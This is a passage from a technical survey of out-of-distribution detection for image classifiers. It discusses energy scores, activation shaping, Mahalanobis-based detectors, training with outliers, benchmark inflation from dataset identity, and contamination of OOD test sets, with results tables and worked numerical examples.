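| 10, 0, 0 | 99.99%, 0.005%, 0.005% | −10.0 |
| 2, −8, −8 | 99.99%, 0.005%, 0.005% | −2.0 |

The energy score can separate these two images even though the MSP cannot. Liu and colleagues found a similar pair of real images. A CIFAR-10 image had a top probability of 1.0 and an energy of −11.19, while an image of a house number had a top probability of 0.99 and an energy of −7.11.

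They also fine-tuned networks to widen the gap, with a large collection of web images as outliers. The extra training loss is the average of

max(0, E(x_in) − m_in)² + max(0, m_out − E(x_out))²

If m_in is −23 and m_out is −5, the loss penalises ID images with an energy above −23 and outliers with an energy below −5. (The paper prints the candidate values for the two margins the wrong way round, which would not create a gap.) The results, averaged over six OOD datasets, were:

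| Method | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-100 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 51.0% | 0.909 | 80.4% | 0.755 |
| ODIN | 35.7% | 0.911 | 74.6% | 0.774 |
| Energy | 33.0% | 0.919 | 73.6% | 0.796 |
| Mahalanobis | 37.1% | 0.933 | 54.0% | 0.841 |
| Outlier exposure | 8.5% | 0.983 | 58.1% | 0.852 |
| Energy with fine-tuning | 3.3% | 0.989 | 47.6% | 0.885 |

Without fine-tuning, the energy score lowered the FPR95 on CIFAR-10 by 18 percentage points but raised the AUROC by only 0.01. The MSP had the higher AUROC on house numbers and textures. Fine-tuning made a much larger difference and left the classification error on CIFAR-10 at about 5%.

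### Does energy track density?

Liu and colleagues describe energy as "theoretically aligned" with the density of the inputs. The example above is a good test of this claim because each of the first image's three logits is exactly 8 higher than the corresponding logit for the second. Under the formula for p(x), the first image is therefore exp(8), or about 3,000, times as likely as the second.

Ordinary training provides no evidence for that ratio. Its loss, the cross-entropy, is minus the log of the softmax probability of the correct class. Adding the same number to all of an image's logits leaves this probability unchanged, even if the number differs from image to image. One classifier therefore corresponds to infinitely many densities, all with the same training loss, and the derivation doesn't show that the one implied by the energy resembles the data's true density.

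In practice the common level isn't arbitrary, because the average logit tends to stay small. The output layer starts with small weights, so the sum of its weight vectors also starts small. For any image, the gradients of the loss with respect to the logits sum to zero, so plain gradient descent never changes that sum, and the usual penalty on large weights shrinks it. If the average logit were exactly zero, both images in the example would have logits of about 6.7, −3.3 and −3.3, and the same energy of −6.7.

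Energy would then mostly measure how far the top logit rises above the rest. ODIN measures nearly the same thing at high temperatures, which may be why the two methods' results in the table are so close. Liu and colleagues' finding that raising the temperature T made ID and OOD inputs harder to separate also supports this. With K classes, the energy is −T · log Σ_i exp(f_i/T), which approaches −T · log K minus the average logit as T grows. In the limit, only this common level still varies between inputs.

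Training can make energy track density if the loss includes p(x), as in the Joint Energy-based Model (JEM), which Grathwohl and colleagues published in 2020. A perfect fit would make −E equal to the log density plus a constant, but Section 4's objections to using density as a detector would still apply. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, JEM's likelihood had an AUROC of 0.67 for CIFAR-10 against house numbers, while the energy of an ordinary classifier reached 0.91. Evidently, the energy score's success doesn't come from estimating density well. Fine-tuning with outliers fixes the level of the logits, but it trains the network to separate the training data from those outliers, so the resulting score is closer to a likelihood ratio than to a density.

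### Different features with the same energy

Energy also misses any difference between inputs that the last layer removes. If a network has 512 features and ten classes, this layer turns 512 numbers into ten, so the features can change in at least 502 independent directions without affecting any logit. Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues pointed out in *FEVER-OOD* (2025) that an OOD input can differ greatly from an ID input in these directions and still have the same energy. It would also have the same MSP. In other directions, a change of length d in the features may alter the logits by as little as σ_min · d, where σ_min is the smallest singular value of the last layer's weight matrix. If σ_min is 0.01, a change of 10 units may move the logits by only 0.1.

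Isaac-Medina and colleagues tried two main remedies, which were an extra linear layer that first reduces the number of features and a training penalty that grows as σ_min shrinks. When they applied these to methods that already train energy scores with artificial outliers, FPR95 fell from 33.7% to 28.2% on CIFAR-10, from 51.0% to 42.8% on CIFAR-100 and from 39.3% to 36.5% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

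The extra layer still leaves the blind spot, because two consecutive linear layers still reduce 512 numbers to ten. The information is just lost at an earlier step. The improvement more likely comes from how the features adapt during training.

A detector can instead measure the neglected part of the features directly. In ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) add it to the logits as an extra class, because some OOD inputs are easy to detect from the features and hard to detect from the logits, while for others it is the other way round. The method works as follows:

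1. Shift the origin of the feature space so that the logits no longer need added constants.
2. Find the directions in which the training features vary most, which form the principal space.
3. Measure the residual of a new image, the length of the part of its feature vector that lies outside the principal space.
4. Multiply the residual by α, the sum of the training images' top logits divided by the sum of their residuals. This gives a virtual logit on the same scale as the real ones.
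5. Apply the softmax to all the logits and use the virtual class's probability as the OOD score.

Suppose the training images have an average top logit of 10 and an average residual of 2, so α is 5. A new image with logits of 10, 0 and 0 and a residual of 1.5 gets a virtual logit of 7.5 and an OOD probability of 8%. If the logits stay the same but the residual is 3, the virtual logit is 15 and the probability is 99%, although the energy has not changed. Ranking inputs by this probability gives the same order as ranking them by the energy plus α times the residual.

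### Clipping and shaping activations

Other methods keep the energy score but edit the features before computing it. Sun, Guo and Li (2021) noticed that OOD images often produce very high activations in a few units, while the average activation on ID images is similar across units. Their method, *ReAct*, replaces every activation above a limit c with c and recomputes the logits.

For example, if a logit is the sum of four activations, an ID image with activations of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 gets a logit of 3.0, and an OOD image with activations of 3.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 gets 3.5. Clipping activations at c = 1 leaves the first logit at 3.0 and lowers the second to 1.3.

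On ImageNet, with the widely used network ResNet-50, ReAct lowered the average FPR95 of the energy score from 58.4% to 31.4%. The result depends on the clipping limit. The best limit was the 90th percentile of ID activations, which Sun, Guo and Li chose using images of random noise in place of OOD data. The 80th percentile gave an FPR95 of 41.5%, and the 65th gave 74.6%, which is worse than no clipping. On CIFAR-10, ReAct lowered FPR95 only slightly, from 35.6% to 32.9%.

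*Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) does almost the opposite. Its method, ASH, sets most of an image's activations to zero and keeps only the highest. The simplest version, ASH-P, does only this. ASH-S also multiplies the remaining activations by exp(Q/Q_p), where Q is the sum of all the original activations and Q_p is the sum of those kept. ASH-S had an average FPR95 of 15.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with 23.5% for ASH-P, and the paper also reports leading results on ImageNet with a ResNet.

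These results do not carry over to many other networks. Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured the following average AUROCs on ImageNet:

| Network | Energy | ReAct | ASH-S | RAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.840 | 0.872 | 0.897 | 0.866 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.768 | 0.843 | 0.562 | 0.838 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.594 | 0.809 | 0.269 | 0.849 |
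| ViT-B/16 | 0.724 | 0.791 | 0.227 | 0.815 |

On the last two networks, ASH-S ranks most OOD images as more familiar than ID images. Guglielmo and Masana attribute this to negative activations. A ResNet ends in ReLUs, so its features are never negative and Q/Q_p is at least 1. Most newer networks don't end in ReLUs, so their features can be negative. If the activations are 3, 1, −3 and −3 and ASH-S keeps the first two, the total Q is −2, the kept sum Q_p is 4, and ASH-S multiplies the kept activations by exp(−0.5), or 0.61, when it should increase them.

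This can't be the whole explanation, because ASH-P doesn't multiply any activations and still had an AUROC of 0.223 on the ViT. Removing the lowest activations is mostly harmless when they are near zero, but in the ViT the lowest ones are negative and may be large in magnitude.

RAS, Guglielmo and Masana's own method, avoids both problems. It replaces an image's highest activation with the average highest activation across ID images, its second-highest with the average second-highest, and so on, so that images differ only in the order of their features. RAS has no settings to tune, and it was the most consistent method in the table, though not the best on the ResNet.

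### The same scores on 44 networks

Müller and Hein compared most of these detectors. The table gives the average FPR95 over their five OOD datasets for some of the networks.

| Network | MSP | Energy | Energy with ReAct | ASH-S | ViM | Nearest neighbours | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 72.0% | 95.9% | 99.4% | 80.3% | 53.1% | 67.8% | 49.5% | 52.0% |
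| ResNet-50, contrastive training | 54.0% | 47.3% | 42.1% | 40.6% | 72.0% | 47.0% | 95.5% | 44.5% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 61.4% | 90.9% | 86.9% | 99.5% | 52.8% | 58.7% | 54.2% | 44.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B, pretrained on a larger ImageNet | 41.7% | 40.1% | 36.0% | 88.5% | 29.5% | 37.2% | 33.6% | 24.3% |
| ViT-B/16, pretrained on a larger ImageNet | 46.5% | 33.7% | 36.0% | 94.9% | 26.9% | 54.3% | 25.7% | 28.3% |
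| Average of all 44 | 52.7% | 53.0% | 51.0% | 90.7% | 41.9% | 48.9% | 42.5% | 34.9% |

On average, energy was no better than the MSP. Training mattered as much as architecture. The first two rows are both ResNet-50s, but energy with ReAct was worse than guessing, which would score 95%, on one and among the best methods on the other, and the Mahalanobis distance did the reverse. The ResNet-50 on which ReAct did well in 2021 had an accuracy of 75%, while the one in the first row reaches 81% with a different training procedure. The OOD datasets also differ. A good result on one network is therefore weak evidence that a score will work on another. Mahalanobis++ varied less than most methods and was the best on 30 of the 44 networks.

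### Using several layers

Apart from the full method of Lee and colleagues, all these detectors use only the last layers of the network. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) tested whether earlier layers help, using seven families of large image models. They applied each network's final output step to the features of earlier layers and averaged the confidence scores. A single earlier layer rarely beat the last one. Averaging over several layers clearly helped CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, but made little difference for ViTs trained on class labels. The best set of layers also depended on the ID dataset.

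*MM++*, by Hossain, Bhuian and colleagues (2026), normalises the features of the last layer and one or more earlier layers, joins them into one vector and computes a single Mahalanobis distance. It selects earlier layers at which the variation within classes becomes concentrated in fewer directions, and this selection requires no OOD data.

A distance computed jointly across layers can detect unusual combinations of values that look normal at each layer separately. Suppose two layers each produce one number with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between the numbers is 0.9. An input with values of 1 and −1 is ordinary at each layer, and adding the two squared distances gives 2. The joint squared distance is 20, because the two numbers usually rise and fall together.

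For a ViT on ImageNet, MM++ raised the average AUROC from 0.898 with Mahalanobis++ to 0.922 and lowered the FPR95 from 46.9% to 36.0%. Most of the gain came from a few datasets. The FPR95 fell from 48.3% to 14.5% on textures but rose from 5.2% to 5.7% on photographs of plants and animals. X-Mahalanobis, which adds up separate distances and fine-tunes the classifier, had an AUROC of 0.943. MM++ did better on a ViT than the averaging by Meza De la Jara and colleagues might suggest. This may be because MM++ fits its own means and covariance to the earlier layers instead of relying on an output step trained only for the last layer.

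A reliable covariance estimate was essential. In one test on corrupted photographs, adding a second layer to Mahalanobis++ raised the AUROC only from 0.749 to 0.761. Hossain and colleagues raised it to 0.844 by also using shrinkage, which pulls the estimated covariance towards a multiple of the identity matrix to reduce errors from limited data.

That test used a version of ImageNet in which some classes have far fewer training images than others. MM++ had an average AUROC of 0.839 over six OOD datasets, compared with 0.802 for Mahalanobis++ and 0.533 for nearest neighbours. Nearest neighbours may score poorly because a class with fewer than k training images cannot supply k neighbours by itself. But four of the six datasets contain known ImageNet classes in corrupted, redrawn or newly collected images. On those four, a higher AUROC can also mean that the detector rejects more images that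 the classifier would have labelled correctly.

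## Training with examples of the unknown, 2018 to 2026

Most of the detectors in Section 5 depend on features learned in ordinary training, which may not distinguish unknown inputs from known ones. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* adds a large collection of unrelated examples, called outliers, to the training data and trains the network to be uncertain about them. This encourages the network to learn features that separate known inputs from unknown ones.

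### The loss and the outliers

With K classes, training minimises

average over ID inputs of [−log p(correct class | x)] + λ · average over outliers of [−(1/K) Σ_k log p(k | x)]

The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability. If a cat-and-dog classifier gives an image of an airplane a 95% probability of being a cat, the second term is 1.52, and an even split lowers it to 0.69. The paper sets λ to 0.5 for images and 1 for text.

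A network flexible enough to minimise this loss exactly would output

p(k | x) = (p_in(x) · p_in(k | x) + λ · p_out(x)/K) / (p_in(x) + λ · p_out(x))

where p_in and p_out are the densities of the training data and the outliers. With λ = 1, this is the weighted average that CCU computes from explicit density models (Section 3). The confidence therefore depends on the ratio of the two densities. Suppose there are ten classes, λ is 0.5, and the correct class is never in doubt for ID inputs. The confidence should then be 70% where the two densities are equal and 25% where outliers are ten times as dense. Where both densities are zero the formula has no value, so the loss does not determine the network's confidence on inputs unlike both the training data and the outliers.

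The choice of outliers therefore matters a great deal. For classifiers of small images, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich used web images from 80 Million Tiny Images, after removing those that also appear in CIFAR. For larger images, they used the roughly 22,000 classes of the full ImageNet, minus the usual 1,000, and for text they used Wikipedia. They then tested on other datasets. With the paper's code, *outlier exposure*, they also offer a set of 300,000 web images that excludes the classes of CIFAR and of two scene collections used in testing.

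Fine-tuning a finished classifier for a few passes gave these AUROCs for the MSP, averaged over eight to ten OOD datasets:

| Training data | Without outliers | With outliers |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.980 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.893 | 0.978 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.731 | 0.879 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.649 | 0.922 |
| Scenes (Places365) | 0.665 | 0.906 |
| 20 newsgroups | 0.827 | 0.977 |
| Film reviews | 0.616 | 0.893 |

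The house-number classifier learned to flag emojis and photographed letters, although its training outliers were natural photographs. Fine-tuning with outliers raised the classification error on CIFAR-10 only from 5.16% to 5.27%, and training with them from the start lowered it to 4.26%. Outliers also helped a density model with the problem from Section 4. Fine-tuning PixelCNN++ to give outliers a lower likelihood than CIFAR-10 images raised its AUROC against house numbers from 0.158 to 0.758.

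The averages include easy cases such as random noise. Exposure helped least with unknown classes that closely resemble known ones. For a CIFAR-100 classifier tested on CIFAR-10, the AUROC rose only from 0.754 to 0.757. For a scene classifier tested on 69 new kinds of scene, it rose from 0.615 to 0.631.

Variety among the outliers mattered more than their number. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained with outliers from ten CIFAR-100 classes had an average AUPR of 78.5%. The average rose to 85.1% with 30 classes, and adding more hardly helped. Using only 50,000 of the 80 million web images as outliers made almost no difference.

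### Generating outliers

Artificial outliers would save the work of collecting real ones and could be made to closely resemble the known classes. The simplest kind, training images with added noise, did not help because the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern. Kimin Lee and colleagues had tried training an image generator, a generative adversarial network (GAN), alongside the classifier to produce images near the boundary between classes. On CIFAR-10 this raised the MSP's average AUROC from 0.881 to 0.896, and further fine-tuning with real outliers raised it to 0.972. The comparison used the GAN's default settings, whereas Lee's group had tuned the settings separately for each OOD dataset.

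Image generators have improved greatly since then. *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SynOOD, a method that starts from a real training image, such as a photograph of a panda. A language model lists what else is in the picture, perhaps bamboo and a railing, and a diffusion model redraws the image around those things. SynOOD then uses the energy score of an ordinary classifier to adjust the noise from which the diffusion model starts, and repeats this three times. The result should look much like the original photograph without showing a panda.

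They used these images to fine-tune a CLIP-based detector that compares each image with the names of known classes and a list of other words. On ImageNet, this raised average AUROC by 2.8 percentage points over earlier methods and lowered FPR95 by 11.1 points. Artificial outliers can evidently be useful now, though the 2018 comparison with real outliers used a much weaker generator and a different kind of classifier.

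### Adding an "unknown" class

The other obvious design is an extra class for the outliers, as in Section 2. In the ideal case the probability of this class is

λ · p_out(x) / (p_in(x) + λ · p_out(x))

which depends on the same ratio of densities. One advantage is that the extra class separates novelty from ambiguity. Outlier exposure trains a classifier to give an airplane the same 50–50 as the blurred photograph from Section 1, whereas with an extra class only the airplane should get a high probability of "unknown".

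*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* nevertheless found that adding an extra class worked less well than training the network to give the known classes equal probabilities on unknown examples. To test what such a class learns, Li and colleagues, who devised the airplane example in Section 1, trained a network on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "unknown" class. When they tested it on the other 96 classes, it recognised bottles and cans as unknown but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups.

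Two outlier classes are very few, and the 2018 results suggest that more variety would have helped. But the experiment shows that neither the formula nor the training data determines which side of the boundary a hamster belongs on, so the network can put it with the porcupines. Li and colleagues conclude that the outliers must represent the unknowns expected in use, which is often unrealistic. In driving, for instance, each new kind of obstacle may differ from the last.

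### The cost to familiar classes in new conditions

Li and colleagues also found that outlier exposure can make the classifier less accurate. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with small ImageNet photographs from 597 other classes as outliers. Detection improved on most datasets of new classes, though not on handwritten digits, which look nothing like the outliers. But accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points on images of the known classes under covariate shift. These images came from two similar collections, STL-10 and CINIC-10, and from CIFAR-10 with added blur, noise, fog and other corruptions.

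Part of this loss may come from the choice of data, because STL-10 and CINIC-10 also contain ImageNet photographs. A network can lower its training loss on the outliers by becoming uncertain about anything that looks like an ImageNet photograph, including one of a known class. But this can't explain the loss on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. A user who wants a classifier to cope with new cameras or bad weather should therefore measure this loss before adopting the method.

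Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AOE* that the even labels used in outlier exposure reduce the separation between ID and OOD scores. A school bus looks more like a truck than like a cat, but outlier exposure trains the network to give "truck" and "cat" the same probability, which they call over-softening. Their method instead divides the network's own logits for each outlier by a temperature T and uses the resulting probabilities as the label. Training also adjusts T, with a loss term that pulls the softened labels towards an even split.

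For example, a school bus might get logits of 4 for truck, 1 for cat and 0 for dog, which correspond to probabilities of 94%, 5% and 2%. With T = 2, the label becomes 74%, 16% and 10%, which lowers the confidence but keeps the order. Repeating this often enough would also lead to an even split, but more slowly, and meanwhile the ordinary classification loss continues to train the network to recognize trucks.

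Wan and colleagues compared the methods on a ResNet-18, using datasets from the OpenOOD benchmark. The table gives FPR95 as defined in Section 1:

| Test | MSP, no outliers | Outlier exposure | Extra class | AOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near-OOD | 48.2% | 19.8% | 22.6% | 17.4% |
| CIFAR-10, far-OOD | 31.7% | 13.1% | 14.4% | 10.6% |
| CIFAR-100, near-OOD | 54.8% | 30.7% | 30.5% | 30.1% |
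| CIFAR-100, far-OOD | 58.7% | 54.8% | 51.1% | 46.1% |
| 200 ImageNet classes, near-OOD | 54.8% | 52.6% | 51.6% | 50.8% |
| 200 ImageNet classes, far-OOD | 35.4% | 35.2% | 34.3% | 33.1% |

AOE did best throughout, with its largest gain on CIFAR-100 against far-OOD images. About half of that gain did not depend on preserving the outliers' resemblance to the known classes, since random soft labels alone lowered FPR95 from 54.8% to 50.2%. With a WideResNet, AOE only improved on outlier exposure from 36.3% to 35.0%. Wan and colleagues also expect little benefit when the outliers resemble none of the known classes, because the softened labels are then nearly even anyway.

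AOE only partly answers Li and colleagues. On ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, accuracy was 95.1% without outliers, 94.6% with outlier exposure and 94.8% with AOE. But Li and colleagues found the large loss in accuracy on covariate-shifted images, and results on ordinary images do not show that AOE prevents it.

In the table, outlier exposure on CIFAR-100 helped far more with near-OOD images than with far-OOD ones, the reverse of what the 2018 results would suggest. The near-OOD images come from CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, and the training outliers come from other Tiny ImageNet classes. Exposure had hardly helped against CIFAR-10 in 2018, so most of the gain probably comes from the Tiny ImageNet test images, which share a source with the outliers. In the last two rows, the known classes and the outliers both come from ImageNet, so the network cannot separate them by source, and exposure barely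 helps.

### Recognising a dataset instead of novelty

In *Dataset identity, not novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) measured this effect for detectors fitted to an already trained network. Researchers often use some OOD images to choose the settings of such detectors, as they did with house numbers for the full Mahalanobis detector in Section 5. Testing on new images from the same dataset shows that a detector has not memorised particular pictures, but it may still have learned to recognise the dataset.

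Lee and Kang split the ID images and each OOD dataset into halves, one for fitting and one for testing, and compared two protocols:

- In the within protocol, they fit the detector on the ID half and on half of the OOD dataset that they will test it on.
- In the hold-out protocol, they fit it on the same ID half and on halves of all the other OOD datasets.

Both protocols test on the same images, so the difference in AUROC, called inflation, is what the detector gained from exposure to that particular dataset. The comparison covered 11 public ImageNet networks with five OOD datasets, and six CIFAR-100 architectures, each trained three times, with six OOD datasets.

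For comparison they needed a good score that fits nothing to OOD data. Their VarRatio score is

S(x) = log min_c d_c(x) − log Var_c d_c(x)

where d_c is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the mean of class c, with normalised features as in Mahalanobis++. A higher S means less familiar. An input scores high if it is far from every class, or if its distances to all the classes are much the same. The average AUROCs were:

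| What Lee and Kang fitted to OOD data | ImageNet, within | ImageNet, hold-out | CIFAR-100, within | CIFAR-100, hold-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (VarRatio) | 0.8913 | 0.8913 | 0.8084 | 0.8084 |
| One constant | 0.8991 | 0.8939 | 0.8228 | 0.8075 |
| Linear fit on 13 summary scores | 0.9209 | 0.9015 | 0.8523 | 0.8042 |
| Neural network on the same 13 scores | 0.9337 | 0.8984 | 0.8762 | 0.7977 |
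| Linear fit on all features | 0.9891 | 0.9165 | 0.9451 | 0.7470 |

On ImageNet, the linear fit on all features scores a nearly perfect 0.9891, but only 0.9165 on a dataset it has not seen. That is still better than VarRatio, so some of what it learned carries over. On CIFAR-100, it drops from 0.9451 to 0.7470, well below the score that requires no fitting. The difference is even larger at a fixed threshold. The linear fit's FPR95 rises from 5.0% under the within protocol to 35.3% under the hold-out protocol on ImageNet, and from 26.2% to 79.8% on CIFAR-100.

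Ordinary overfitting does not account for most of this inflation. When Lee and Kang kept the 13 summary scores but increased the number of fitted parameters from 13 to about 540,000, the inflation on ImageNet rose only from 1.9 to 3.6 percentage points. The information given to the detector made a larger difference. They gave a linear fit the list of an image's distances to all the classes, either in the usual order or sorted by size. Sorting keeps the same numbers but hides which class each distance belongs to. The unsorted list produced more inflation on all 17 networks. Its inflation was 8.3 points on ImageNet and 16.8 on CIFAR-100, compared with 3.1 and 6.8 for the sorted list.

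A detector that is given the classes an image is near can learn, for example, that images from a texture collection tend to lie near the "honeycomb" class. This helps it detect other textures but not an unfamiliar plant.

Geometry explains the size of the effect. For OOD dataset t, let Δ_t be the vector from the average ID input to the average input of that dataset, in whatever space the detector uses. The within protocol lets a linear detector point straight along Δ_t. In the hold-out protocol it points along the average for the other datasets, at an angle θ_t to Δ_t. The separation it loses is

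‖Δ_t‖ · (1 − cos θ_t)

measured in standard deviations. If the length is 2 and the cosine is 0.9, the separation falls from 2 to 1.8, and the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.90. With a cosine of 0.4, the separation falls to 0.8 and the AUROC to 0.71. On ImageNet the cosine averaged 0.91 for inputs that hide class identity and 0.42 for those that reveal it. The formula assumes that ID and OOD inputs have the same covariance, but its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.973 with the measured losses.

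### Why one constant is safe to tune

Researchers commonly choose a single constant on one OOD dataset that the benchmark sets aside for validation, and Lee and Kang found no inflation from this. They tested it with the score

min_c d_c(x) − α · Var_c d_c(x)

where α is the only number to choose. After choosing α on the designated dataset, they measured average AUROCs of 0.8940 on ImageNet and 0.8074 on CIFAR-100. Choosing it under the hold-out protocol gave 0.8941 and 0.8073.

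One reason is that α only changes the balance between two quantities, neither of which reveals the class an image is near, so it can hold almost no information about a particular dataset. Another is that only one of the test sets, the designated dataset, is used to choose α. The other four on ImageNet and the other five on CIFAR-100 play no part in the choice, so the reported average is already mostly a hold-out result. When Lee and Kang instead tuned α separately on each test set, this inflated the AUROC by 0.5 points on ImageNet and 1.5 on CIFAR-100.

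They conclude that anything more flexible than one constant is unsafe to fit, but they fitted the larger detectors on the dataset under test instead of the designated one. A larger detector fitted only on the designated dataset would also give a mostly uninflated average, though perhaps a poor one. Even when tuning doesn't inflate the results, it may not help much. The tuned constant scored 0.3 points higher than VarRatio on ImageNet and 0.1 points lower on CIFAR-100.

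Lee and Kang found that more varied outliers help, as they had in 2018. With the unsorted distances on CIFAR-100, the hold-out AUROC was 0.670 when fitting on one other OOD dataset and 0.761 when fitting on five, and it was still rising when they ran out of datasets. They did not retrain any networks with outliers, so their figures do not measure how much of outlier exposure's gain depends on the dataset.

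## Harder benchmarks and the role of ordinary accuracy, 2021 to 2026

Lee and Kang's detectors learned to recognise a test dataset from examples of it. On many early tests, detectors didn't need such examples because the OOD images also differed from the training images in texture, colour or sharpness. From 2021 onwards, researchers built tests with fewer of these clues and used them to measure how much the specialised detectors add to a well-trained classifier.

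### Why the early tests were easy

Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, trained a small network on four CIFAR-10 classes and recorded the strongest activation after each of its four blocks of layers. Images from the other six classes produced much the same activations as the known classes in the early blocks and differed only in later ones. Images of house numbers already differed in the early blocks, which respond mostly to edges and textures, and differed less in the later ones. A detector can therefore separate house numbers from CIFAR-10 using simple image statistics alone. The density models in Section 4 also responded to such statistics, but they wrongly rated house numbers as more likely than CIFAR-10 images.

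Some tests were easier still. The scaled-down photographs that Liang and colleagues used for ODIN contain obvious artefacts, so *OpenOOD v1.5* leaves them out.

Open-set researchers usually took known and unknown classes from the same dataset to avoid a change of source. For example, they might treat six CIFAR-10 classes as known and the other four as unknown. But with so few classes, it is unclear what should count as a new class. In a related test, a network might learn to classify airplanes, cars, ships and trucks and then have to reject bees and babies, which are very different from vehicles.

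### Accuracy on the known classes

*Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) compared classifiers' accuracy on known classes with their AUROC for detecting unknown ones. On the usual small tests, the correlation was 0.95 for the MSP and two versions of ARPL, then a leading open-set method. The correlation was measured across datasets, so it partly reflects that handwritten digits are easier than Tiny ImageNet on both measures.

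Their ImageNet experiment avoids this problem, because all the networks had the same known classes. The correlation was 0.88 for unknown classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for less similar classes. Among ResNets alone, it was at least 0.99 in both cases.

They also improved a single classifier step by step. It learned 20 Tiny ImageNet classes and had to reject the other 180:

| Change, added to those above | Accuracy | AUROC |
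|---|---|---|
| 100 passes through the training data, MSP | 64.3% | 0.689 |
| Maximum logit instead of MSP | 64.3% | 0.696 |
| 200 passes and a better learning-rate schedule | 77.7% | 0.748 |
| Stronger random alterations of the training images | 79.8% | 0.766 |
| 600 passes | 82.5% | 0.782 |
| Gradual start to training, and label smoothing | 84.2% | 0.830 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 85.3% | 0.840 |

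Label smoothing trains the network to assign the correct class a probability below 100%. The step that introduced it raised accuracy by less than 2 percentage points but accounted for about a third of the gain in AUROC, so higher accuracy did not explain the whole gain.

Earlier papers had compared their methods with an MSP baseline of 0.577 on this test, from networks trained for only 30 passes through the training data. Across six standard tests, the better-trained classifier with the maximum logit beat the published baselines by an average of 15.6 percentage points. When Vaze and colleagues gave the stronger version of ARPL the same training improvements, its average AUROC was within 0.1 points of the plain classifier's. Much of the apparent progress in open-set recognition had therefore come from comparing new methods with poorly trained classifiers.

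### The maximum logit

The maximum logit is the highest raw class score, S(x) = max_k f_k(x). Vaze and colleagues chose it because unknown images have shorter feature vectors (Section 2), which they traced to training. They observed that training lengthens the features of known images, which lowers the loss when the answer is right. On difficult images, where the answer may be wrong, long features increase the loss from mistakes, so the network learns to keep them short. It then tends to treat unknown images like difficult ones and give them short features too.

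If the last layer adds no constants, doubling the length of a feature vector doubles every logit. If the logits go from 4, 1 and 0 to 8, 2 and 0, the maximum logit doubles, but the maximum softmax probability (MSP) rises only from 94% to 99.7%. The softmax therefore compresses the information about length but does not remove it, although the paper's wording might suggest that it does. When one logit is far above the rest, the maximum logit is almost the same as the energy score with its sign reversed. For logits of 8, 2 and 0, the energy is −8.00.

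Vaze and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the link with accuracy. With unlimited data, a classifier that minimises the usual loss has exact probabilities, so a better classifier should more reliably be uncertain when it is wrong. This argument explains less than the observation about feature length, because it concerns only errors on ID inputs. Section 2 showed that even exact probabilities can be near certainty on an input unlike any training example.

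### The Semantic Shift Benchmark

Vaze and colleagues then built tests in which the unknown classes differ from the known ones in a defined way. Their Semantic Shift Benchmark uses images of birds, cars and aircraft, with each set divided into known and unknown types. For birds, labels record 312 visual attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. The researchers rate an unknown species as harder if it shares more attributes with a known one.

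For ImageNet, the benchmark uses 2,000 further classes from a larger version of the dataset. ImageNet arranges its classes in a tree by meaning, and the benchmark ranks each new class by the sum of its distances in the tree to all 1,000 known classes. The 1,000 classes with the smallest totals form the hard set, SSB-hard, and the easy set contains more distant classes.

The maximum logit's AUROC was lower for hard unknown classes than for easy ones, falling from 0.883 to 0.793 on birds, from 0.907 to 0.823 on aircraft, and from 0.787 to 0.728 on ImageNet. ARPL did slightly better on ImageNet but worse on birds and aircraft. Increasing the number of randomly chosen unknown ImageNet classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered the AUROC by only about 0.6 points. Similarity to the known classes evidently matters much more than the number of unknown classes, which the openness formula in Section 2 measures.

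### Known classes in the test sets

The ImageNet sets had a serious flaw. *In or Out?* checked 400 random images from each of several popular OOD test sets, ignoring unclear cases, and found many that showed one of ImageNet's 1,000 known classes:

| OOD test set | Images showing a known class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, easy | 53.4% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, hard | 41.6% |
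| The 360 dropped categories used to test OpenMax | 26.9% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

In some cases the classes overlap. Places has a "hayfield" category, for instance, and ImageNet has a "hay" class. In other cases, the picture also contains a known object. A picture of a table knife, for example, may include a plate.

This contamination penalises better classifiers. In one example, a vision transformer correctly recognised a pole beside a desert road, and the test counted its confidence as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 failed to recognise the pole, so its low confidence counted as a success.

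The effect on the scores can be large. If a share c of the OOD images show known classes, and a detector treats these like ordinary ID images but separates all the others perfectly, its AUROC is

(1 − c) · 1 + c · 0.5

or 0.79 for SSB-hard, with an FPR95 of about 40%. A detector can exceed this AUROC only by rating contaminated images as less familiar than ordinary ones. Networks do seem to do this, since the maximum logit reached 0.787 on the easy set, where the formula gives 0.733. Many of the known objects may be in the background or look unusual. Contamination may also have weakened the correlation with accuracy on that set, because more accurate networks are more likely to recognise such objects.

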